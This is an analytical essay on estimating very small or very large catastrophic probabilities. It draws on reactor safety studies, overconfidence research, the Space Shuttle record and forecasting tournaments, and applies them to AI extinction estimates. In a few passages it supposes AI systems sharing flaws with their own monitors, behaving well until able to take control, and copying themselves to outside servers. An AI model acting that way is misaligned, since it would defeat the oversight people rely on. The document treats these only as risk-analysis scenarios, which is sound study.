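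The accident record tests only part of WASH-1400. No reactor accident has killed 1,000 people soon afterwards. That fits the study's comparison with meteors, but it would also fit a risk thousands of times higher. If such accidents happened on average once every 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the 20,000 reactor-years so far. WASH-740's guesses were about large releases of radioactive material, so they are most fairly compared with Chernobyl and Fukushima. Two such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the highest guess and 100,000 times the lowest.

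### Two readings of the record

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, conclude that reactor safety assessments do not deserve the trust governments place in them. They write that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. In their view, people trust engineers because experience keeps confirming their claims, as when bridges stay up. Reactors are too few and too varied for experience to confirm a very low accident rate.

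The French manufacturer Areva, for example, told a British regulator that its new reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million reactor-years. If the true rate of such accidents were three in N reactor-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. To support Areva's figure with 95% confidence, reactors of that design would therefore have to run for 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take 400 reactors 12,000 years.

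Defenders of the calculations can reply that a world average combines reactors with different designs and sites. WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design with a known instability and no Western-style containment building, and Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis. American reactors alone have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400's estimate implies an expected 0.25 accidents over that many reactor-years, and a 22% chance of at least one.

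Reactors have also changed, partly because risk assessment revealed their weak points. Astral Codex Ten reports that the rate of nuclear "events", most of them small failures, fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and credits the lessons of risk assessment. Better training and the shock of the accidents may also have contributed. Johnson, in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, puts the typical core-melt risk for today's American reactors at about one in 100,000 per year. The absence of a core melt anywhere since 2011 does little to test that figure, because even at the old average of one in 6,700, there would be a better than 40% chance of none in the roughly 5,500 reactor-years since.

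The objection to pooling has limits. Leaving out Chernobyl and all reactors of its type removes only several hundred reactor-years and still leaves two accidents, twice the number WASH-1400 would predict. If analysts explain away each accident as a special case after it happens, no record could count against their estimates. Downer and Ramana accuse governments of doing this with Chernobyl and Fukushima. To avoid this, analysts need to decide which reactors count before the next accident.

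Fukushima is a particular problem for the defence. WASH-1400 had dismissed tsunamis as a negligible risk because designers must plan for the largest waves expected. Fukushima's owner had considered a higher sea wall and rejected it. In 2011 the earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled its backup generators. A cause that the study had set aside was therefore decisive in three of the five cases of core damage.

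Both readings can be largely right because they apply best to different numbers. The criticism that estimates were off by orders of magnitude fits claimed probabilities of one in a million or less. WASH-1400's figure was off by a factor of about three for the average reactor, and perhaps not off at all. The study also did better than the guesses it replaced, which suggests that splitting an accident into steps is worthwhile when many of those steps have been seen to fail.

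### Missing branches and split categories

Lewis and colleagues could not rule out that the trees had missed an important route to a core melt, and some members of the group had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The same year, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out.

Their tree showed reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw the whole tree attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch. Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Anyone who noticed should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

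| Branches removed | "All other problems" should rise to | Actual average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The first group moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to the last branch, and the second group moved somewhat over a quarter. Car mechanics were also poor at noticing the gaps, so expertise alone did not prevent the error. People also gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

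Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied the second effect in 1994 and called it unpacking. They asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Naming the parts seems to remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. But in 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a category into unusual examples could lower how probable people judged it to be, perhaps because people then think about those examples instead of the common ones.

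In these experiments the answers changed by a factor of between 1.3 and about three, which is much smaller than the disagreement about AI. But the causes of a car failing to start are fairly likely once it has failed, and omissions can matter far more when the listed causes are all very rare. If the probabilities of an analyst's listed causes of disaster add up to one in a billion, and a forgotten cause has a probability of one in a million, the analyst's total is about a thousand times too low.

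### What carries over to AI

Estimates of AI risk can also omit routes to catastrophe, as Carlsmith's six premises do on purpose. A survey could test how much this matters by randomly giving half the respondents a short list of routes and the other half a long one, each with an "anything else" box. If the group with the long list gives a higher total probability, the difference roughly measures how much the list's length affects people's estimates. It wouldn't show which total is right, since a long list may lead people to overestimate the risk.

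Safeguards can also fail from a shared cause in AI, and the problem may be worse there. A company might use one AI model to do a job, a second copy to check the work and a third to watch for misbehaviour. All three could share a flaw from training, as the valves at Browns Ferry shared an air tank. In the control-rod dispute, a possible shared cause made a difference of six orders of magnitude in the estimates. Any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards should include evidence that they fail independently.

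Many of the people who estimate AI risk have something to gain from the answer. AI companies have commercial reasons to prefer low figures, and organisations that raise money to prevent catastrophe have reasons to prefer high ones. The AEC's history suggests examining how sponsors use estimates as well as the estimates themselves. The AEC withheld the alarming update of WASH-740 for years, and the comparison with meteors made a very uncertain number look like an established statistic.

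Component data is the main thing that doesn't carry over from reactors to AI. Rasmussen's team could count failures of pumps and valves, though it had to borrow some of the records from other industries. Researchers can test how often a monitor misses a misbehaving AI system, but a more capable system might behave differently once it had a real opportunity to escape. They can't borrow decades of records on that behavior from another industry.

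Reactors also stay much the same for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. A three-year study of one model would describe a system that few people still used. WASH-1400 had trouble extending its results from two reactors to 98 similar ones, and an AI study would have to extend its results to systems that don't exist yet.

Finally, reactor accidents are usually accompanied by many smaller failures. If a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail in turn, and each fails one time in 100, then for every disaster there should be about 100 cases in which the first two fail and the third holds. Engineers can study those cases and correct their estimates. Some AI catastrophes might be preceded by similar warnings, but a system that behaved well until it was able to take control would give few or none. People can also revise their estimates after a core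 melts, which would be impossible after human extinction.

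## Judging a very small or very confident number

Decades of reactor operation showed that one in a million was an implausible yearly rate for core damage. We can't wait for a similar record before judging an estimate of extinction by AI, so we need another way to test figures such as one in a hundred billion or 99.9%. Experiments on overconfidence show how often people are wrong when they feel almost sure. A short formula shows how far to adjust an extreme estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken.

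### How often nearly certain people are wrong

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, for ranges that would contain unknown quantities such as yearly US egg production. The students all knew the basics of decision analysis. Four groups received different instructions for setting the ends of their ranges. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the results.

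| Lower and upper limits | Answers that should fall outside | Answers that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% points | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% points | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | No fixed share | 38% |

Students asked for ranges that would miss the right answer only once in 500 times missed almost as often as students asked for ranges that would miss once in 50. They seem to have given much the same range whatever the instruction, so they were further off target when aiming for rarer misses.

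The ranges between the students' 25% and 75% points were also too narrow. Half the true values should have fallen inside them, but *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many fell outside as inside. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling everyone to widen their ranges was not enough, because people and questions varied so much.

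Feedback helped somewhat. Alpert and Raiffa showed three more groups how badly they had done on ten questions and urged them to widen their ranges. On ten new questions, the share of true answers outside their 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in the third.

In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people pairs of causes of death, asked which one killed more Americans, and asked for the odds that their answer was right.

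| Stated odds of being right | Implied chance of error | Actual share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | about 19% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | about 10% |

The people who gave odds of a million to one were right more often, but their error rate was 100,000 times what those odds implied. They seem to have used "a million to one" to mean little more than "very sure".

Lichtenstein and her co-authors warn against tests with only a few questions, because a single question involving a widespread false belief, such as that potatoes came from Ireland, can make everyone look overconfident. With AI, though, a false belief shared by a whole field is one of the main ways an estimate could go wrong.

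The miss rates also depend on what the researcher asks for. David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards asked some people for ranges and others for the probability that a quantity exceeded a given value, for example that Canada had more than 25 million people. Among those who gave ranges, 34% of the true values fell outside the 98% limits, compared with 5% among those who gave probabilities. Forecasters of AI extinction state a probability for a fixed event, so miss rates above 40% probably exaggerate their overconfidence.

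### Experts and physical constants

Knowing a subject well doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. In a test from the 1970s, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. Because the engineers were all predicting the same event, this is closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

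In a larger and more recent test, published in 2013, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey examined more than 13,000 forecasts of US stock-market returns by senior finance executives. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

Weather forecasters are much better at judging their own uncertainty. In two experiments by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, and 27% and 21% of the actual temperatures fell outside, close to the ideal 25%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, note that doctors also estimate patients' survival reasonably well, while financial analysts greatly overestimate the growth of company earnings. They attribute the forecasters' skill to practice with many similar events and quick feedback. AI researchers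 get no feedback on their estimates of extinction.

Physicists have also been overconfident about their own measurements. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. The true value is about 16 higher, or four times the stated error.

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff counted how often a new measurement of a physical constant landed more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one, for several constants. If the reported errors were right and followed a bell curve, this should have happened 2% of the time, but it happened between 10% and 40% of the time.

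*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) extended the comparison to population and energy forecasts. In the version Shlyakhter later used with Hammitt, the true standard deviation is larger than the reported one by a factor that varies from case to case. A parameter, u, sets how large that factor tends to be, and u = 0 gives the ordinary bell curve. The middle column below gives their figures, and the last column applies their formula to larger errors.

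| Type of estimate | Error of more than 2 reported standard deviations | Error of more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (u = 0) | 5% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Physical and environmental measurements (u = 1) | 25% | 2% |
| Population and energy forecasts (u = 3) | almost 50% | 15% |

For physical measurements, probabilities calculated from a bell curve are wrong by a factor of five at two standard deviations from the mean and by a factor of about 30,000 at five standard deviations. A probability of one in a million from the far end of a bell curve therefore deserves much less trust than a probability of 5% from nearer the middle.

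### When people put rare events too high

All these people gave too little probability to surprises. But people can also greatly overestimate the probability of rare events, as titotal's friend did when he gave a supervolcano a 5% chance out of modesty.

In 1978 Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and two colleagues published a study in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. In one version, participants first learned that motor accidents killed about 50,000. They typically estimated around 180 deaths from botulism, which killed about two people a year, and far too few from heart disease, which killed hundreds of thousands.

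Anchoring could explain both kinds of error. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a theory by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people also anchor on the first number that comes to mind. When people are asked for a range, they start from a best guess and stay too close to it, so the range is too narrow. When they are asked for the probability of a given statement, they may start from 50%, so their answer for an unlikely statement is too high. The evidence is mixed, because the psychologist Gordon Pitz found overconfidence even when he supplied the value and asked for a probability.

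| Task | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Give a range for an unknown quantity | Range too narrow |
| Say how sure you are of your answer to a hard question | Too sure |
| Say how sure you are of your answer to an easy question | Not sure enough |
| Estimate how often a named, rare cause of death occurs | Too high |
| Forecast tomorrow's temperature, with daily feedback | Little error |

Estimating the risk of AI extinction resembles more than one of these tasks. If extinction is a rare event that the survey has just named, people will probably overestimate its probability. But someone who answers one in a hundred billion is also giving odds of a hundred billion to one that it won't happen, and people who give such extreme odds on hard questions are usually too sure. So even if experts are overconfident, their estimates of AI risk could be too high or too low. A sceptic at one in a hundred billion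 and a pessimist at 99.9% could both be overconfident, and correcting for this would raise the sceptic's estimate and lower the pessimist's.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small probability usually comes from an argument, because nobody has observed a billion similar cases. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting figure is the chance of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so:

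P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The AND rule turns each term into a product:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the chance that it is flawed is only one in a thousand, and even if it is flawed, the risk is only one in a thousand.

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, 1,000 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would still be about one in a million if the argument had given one in a trillion, or zero. Two analysts whose arguments give one in a billion and one in a trillion can seem to disagree by three orders of magnitude and still face almost exactly the same risk.

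A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained an error, though most of these errors came from rounding or copying.

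An argument can fail in its background theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

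The most extreme numbers come from particle physics. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Even if the chance of an error in the physics were one in a trillion, and the risk given an error were also one in a trillion, the total risk would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 16 orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

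The safety case for an earlier collider shows that the worry about flaws is realistic. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the yearly risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

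The corrected limit was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

### Why absurd events remain improbable

Even if every argument might be flawed, the formula need not make every absurd disaster fairly likely. Ord and colleagues discuss the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but they argue that there is no plausible way it could, and that refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal.

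The formula also requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and that estimate can be tiny. Suppose someone calculates that a lottery ticket has a one-in-10-million chance of winning. The calculation might be wrong because somebody has rigged the draw, but there is no reason to think they favoured this ticket. Its chance of winning if the draw was rigged is therefore still about one in 10 million, and so is its overall chance. titotal mentions the chance that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year, which nobody can calculate but which is clearly very small.

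A related objection is that an argument's flaws could make the true risk lower as well as higher. titotal uses terrorism as an example. Researchers found a clear mathematical pattern in the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. If the pattern's line on a graph curved very slightly downwards, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

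When an estimate is close to zero, flaws that make it too low matter more than flaws that make it too high, because the true figure can be much further above the estimate than below it. A 50% chance that the true figure is 1,000 times lower roughly halves the estimate, to about 1.5 in a billion, but a one-in-1,000 chance that the true risk is one in 1,000 raises it to about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues also apply the test to their own reasoning. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion should be kept, the weighted average is still about one in 10 million.

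A very small estimate is easier to defend with several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the flaws may have a common cause, as failures of a reactor's backup systems can. Two arguments that rely on the same theory of how AI systems learn would both fail if the theory were wrong.

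### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people disagreed about a very small probability and then learned roughly who was right. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 *Challenger* explosion, which killed seven people. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts that NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches, while the engineers Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100, three orders of magnitude higher. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one.

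The managers couldn't have learned their figure from experience. *Challenger* exploded on the 25th flight, and 24 safe flights are compatible with a risk of one in ten per flight. The figure had to rest on an argument about how carefully NASA built and checked the Shuttle.

Feynman had better evidence of what the risk would be if that argument was flawed. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. He accepted that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. If the managers had given their argument a 10% chance of being flawed and used one in 100 as the risk in that case, the formula would have given about one in 1,000, a hundred times their own figure.

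The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 on average (managers, with 10% doubt) | 0.14 | about 4% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

The 4% is 10% × 39%, because a flaw in the managers' argument would raise the risk on all 135 flights together.

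*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 10% or 70% was wrong. Extreme forecasts are easier to test, and two losses were enough to refute the managers' figure for practical purposes. The engineers' figure fits the record well.

NASA later used what it had learned over the whole programme to recalculate the risk, at around one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. If the early figure is right, even the engineers had underestimated the risk of those flights by a factor of ten. But that figure could be too high, because a one-in-ten risk would have given only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss.

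The managers' mistake was not unusual. *Space Shuttle loss-of-vehicle-and-crew risk* attributes such underestimates to pervasive errors in engineering models, and mentions a prominent engineer who called the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis bridge a "billion to one" event. The United States has about 600,000 bridges. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing in a given year, the country would lose one about every 1,700 years. Examples of such failures leave out the small probabilities that turned out to be right, so they can't show how often engineers make the mistake.

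### Testing the extreme estimates for AI

The same test applies to estimates close to 100%. Suppose someone has an argument that gives a 99.9% chance of extinction, with a 10% chance that it is flawed and a 20% risk if it is:

P(X) = 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 92%

When the estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 99.9% to 92%, the chance of survival rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 12. If the risk without the argument is 20%, an overall estimate of 99% requires the chance of a flaw in the argument to be at most about 1 in 80, even if the argument implies that catastrophe is certain.

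The next table applies a 10% chance of error to both ends of the XPT's range for 2100. The inputs to the formula are illustrative, except for the two starting estimates.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1 in 100 billion becomes | 99.9% becomes | Remaining gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 7.0 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2% | 92% | 1.7 |

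Allowing for error could remove between four and nine of the original gap's eleven orders of magnitude. The reduction depends almost entirely on the risk of extinction assumed if the argument is flawed. A sceptic may think extinction would still be very unlikely, because killing everyone is hard whatever AI can do, while a pessimist may think it would still be quite likely, because other routes to disaster would remain. If each used their own figure, the gap could be wider than any in the table.

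For this reason, analysts shouldn't make the correction on an expert's behalf. They would have to invent the most important number, and the answers would look closer together without anybody having changed their mind. Some experts will also have allowed for their own mistakes already, and a second correction would count the same doubt twice. It is better to ask anyone who answers below one in 10,000 or above 99%:

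1. Does your figure already allow for the chance that your main argument is wrong?
2. If not, how likely is that? Out of 100 arguments that looked as convincing to you on questions this hard, how many would turn out to be wrong?
3. If you learned that your argument was wrong, but not why, what probability would you give?
4. Do you accept the total that these answers imply?

Someone who rejects the total should explain which answer they would change. The third question is the hardest because advanced AI has no track record comparable to Feynman's 2,900 rockets, and people's answers to it could still differ by many orders of magnitude.

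Moderate estimates change little under this test. With a 10% chance of error and a 1% risk if the argument is flawed, the superforecasters' median rises from 0.38% to 0.44% and the AI experts' falls from 3% to 2.8%. The experts' median is then about six times the superforecasters', down from about eight, so neither median depends much on the kind of overconfidence that produces an estimate of one in a hundred billion.

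## Using short-run accuracy to decide whom to believe

Even after a correction for overconfidence, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is several times the superforecasters'. Nobody can have a record of correct extinction forecasts, so researchers have tried to judge the two groups by their forecasts of nearer and smaller events. So far, those forecasts have done little to show whose risk estimates deserve more trust.

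### Why nobody can score the extinction forecasts themselves

The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.99999998 |

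If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts' scores differ by about a hundred-millionth of a point. An organiser who paid $1 million per point would pay only one cent more for the better forecast, despite the difference of four orders of magnitude. The scores barely differ even if the event happens. A logarithmic score separates the forecasts better in that case, because it penalises forecasters by the number of zeros in the probability they gave to what occurred, so the penalties are 4 and 8. But if the event doesn't happen, the logarithmic penalties differ by only 0.00004, and if the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts when it does happen.

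Enough repeated trials could make up for this. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of no event in n trials is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% after about 30,000 trials, or 30,000 years for a yearly risk. The deadlines in the XPT provide far less evidence. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 99.9999% chance that humanity will still be here at the end of 2030, and the AI experts' median implies 99.98%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.0002.

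Only high estimates for short periods are likely to be contradicted within a lifetime. If someone claimed a 10% risk of AI takeover every year, 29 years without a takeover would make the claim hard to defend.

A few months before the XPT, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy here is a question that resolves soon and whose answer is evidence about one that doesn't. The tournament included many questions with early deadlines, partly to find out whether forecasters who were more accurate on them tended to hold any particular view of the long-run risks.

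### The questions that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants and a sample of educated members of the public on these questions. It then sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100.

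Short-run accuracy was no help in deciding whose long-run estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Among groups such as superforecasters and experts answering within their own field, the most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

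The public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile. Yet the college graduates who answered the XPT's extinction questions in percent gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, close to the AI experts' 3%. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate, but their risk estimates differed by a factor of eight.

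A correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even with all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would be consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes any link between skill and beliefs harder to detect, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

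Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly. This is a good reason to be wary of choosing forecasters by their scores on such questions, since a rule that always predicts no change would have a perfect record on human extinction until extinction happened.

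### The underestimate of AI progress

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI systems then achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
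| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Someone worried about AI can argue from this table that the superforecasters don't understand the technology, so their low estimates of the risk deserve less weight. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But this assumes the four results are independent tests, and the same general advance in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single test, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

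The experts may also have been closer on AI because they expected faster technological progress in general. They thought green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters thought $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting fast progress in general would have made forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

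Short-run accuracy also gives sceptics about AI risk little support. They can argue that the superforecasters matched the specialists overall, without the specialists' training, and that forecasts of dramatic change usually fail. But equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer the lower estimate, and the one subject on which the superforecasters clearly trailed was AI.

A deeper problem for both arguments is that accuracy in predicting benchmark scores is evidence about the wrong part of the disagreement. The superforecasters who estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him about major damage and permanent disempowerment, not about whether dangerous systems would be feasible. A person could predict every benchmark correctly and still have no special insight into those later steps.

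Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about the forecasters who foresaw recent AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was largely right about chatbots, AI agents and the cost of training, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Since politics, the economy and geopolitics increasingly affect how AI turns out, a good record of predicting capabilities may be a poor guide to what comes next.

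More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

### Faster progress without a clear change in risk estimates

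Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since the XPT. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists also expected AI agents to do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and AI passed that mark in April.

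Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside tests. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, which fits Nardo's warning that predicting capabilities and predicting society are different skills.

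Sarma and colleagues document that expected dates for advanced AI have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Even very bullish forecasters have revised their dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have also updated their timelines, but the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, much later than 2027 even allowing for the different milestones.

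Whether estimates of catastrophe have moved is much less clear. LEAP's ninth wave gave no earlier LEAP figures, so the nearest baseline is the XPT, where the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. In 2026, after four years of surprisingly fast progress, LEAP's experts gave 0.3% and 2%, which is about the same for 2030 and lower for 2050. But the two panels contain different people, and the XPT's experts were unusually close to the community that worries about extinction, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

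LEAP's conditional forecasts suggest that the change should be modest anyway. On the median expert's figures, someone who thought rapid progress 25% likely and then became certain of it would raise their estimate of a catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. That is an increase of 0.4 orders of magnitude, so learning how fast AI is advancing would leave most of a gap of several orders in place.

### Counting smaller harms

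Nuclear regulators also have too few disasters to count, and they partly make up for this by counting accident precursors, which are incidents involving some but not all of the failures needed for a core melt. Analysts estimate how likely core damage was once those failures had happened. Rasmussen's team, for example, gave the Browns Ferry fire one chance in 300. Analysts can then estimate the rate of core damage by adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years over which the incidents occurred.

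Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce one incident with a one-in-300 chance of core damage, five with a one-in-1,000 chance each and 20 with a one-in-10,000 chance each. These chances add up to 0.0103, which implies one core melt in about 97,000 reactor-years. Testing that rate by waiting for melts would take roughly 300,000 reactor-years.

For AI, people could count the incidents but would disagree about how close each one came to catastrophe. Imagine 50 cases in which an AI agent copies itself to an outside server and staff delete the copy within an hour. An analyst who thinks each case had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe gets a total of about 5%. Another, who thinks the chance was one in a billion, gets one in 20 million. Their totals differ by almost six orders of magnitude even though they agree on what happened. Reactor engineers can narrow such a gap because they know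 which other pumps and valves would have had to fail before the core melted.

Smaller harms can also fail to show whose forecasts are more accurate, because everyone expects them. One LEAP question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, assuming the event happens by 2050, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. This implies chances of roughly 16% and 18% by 2031, so neither group will look much more accurate than the other, whether or not the event occurs by then. The public gave only a 35% chance by 2050, so an early disaster would count more against its forecast.

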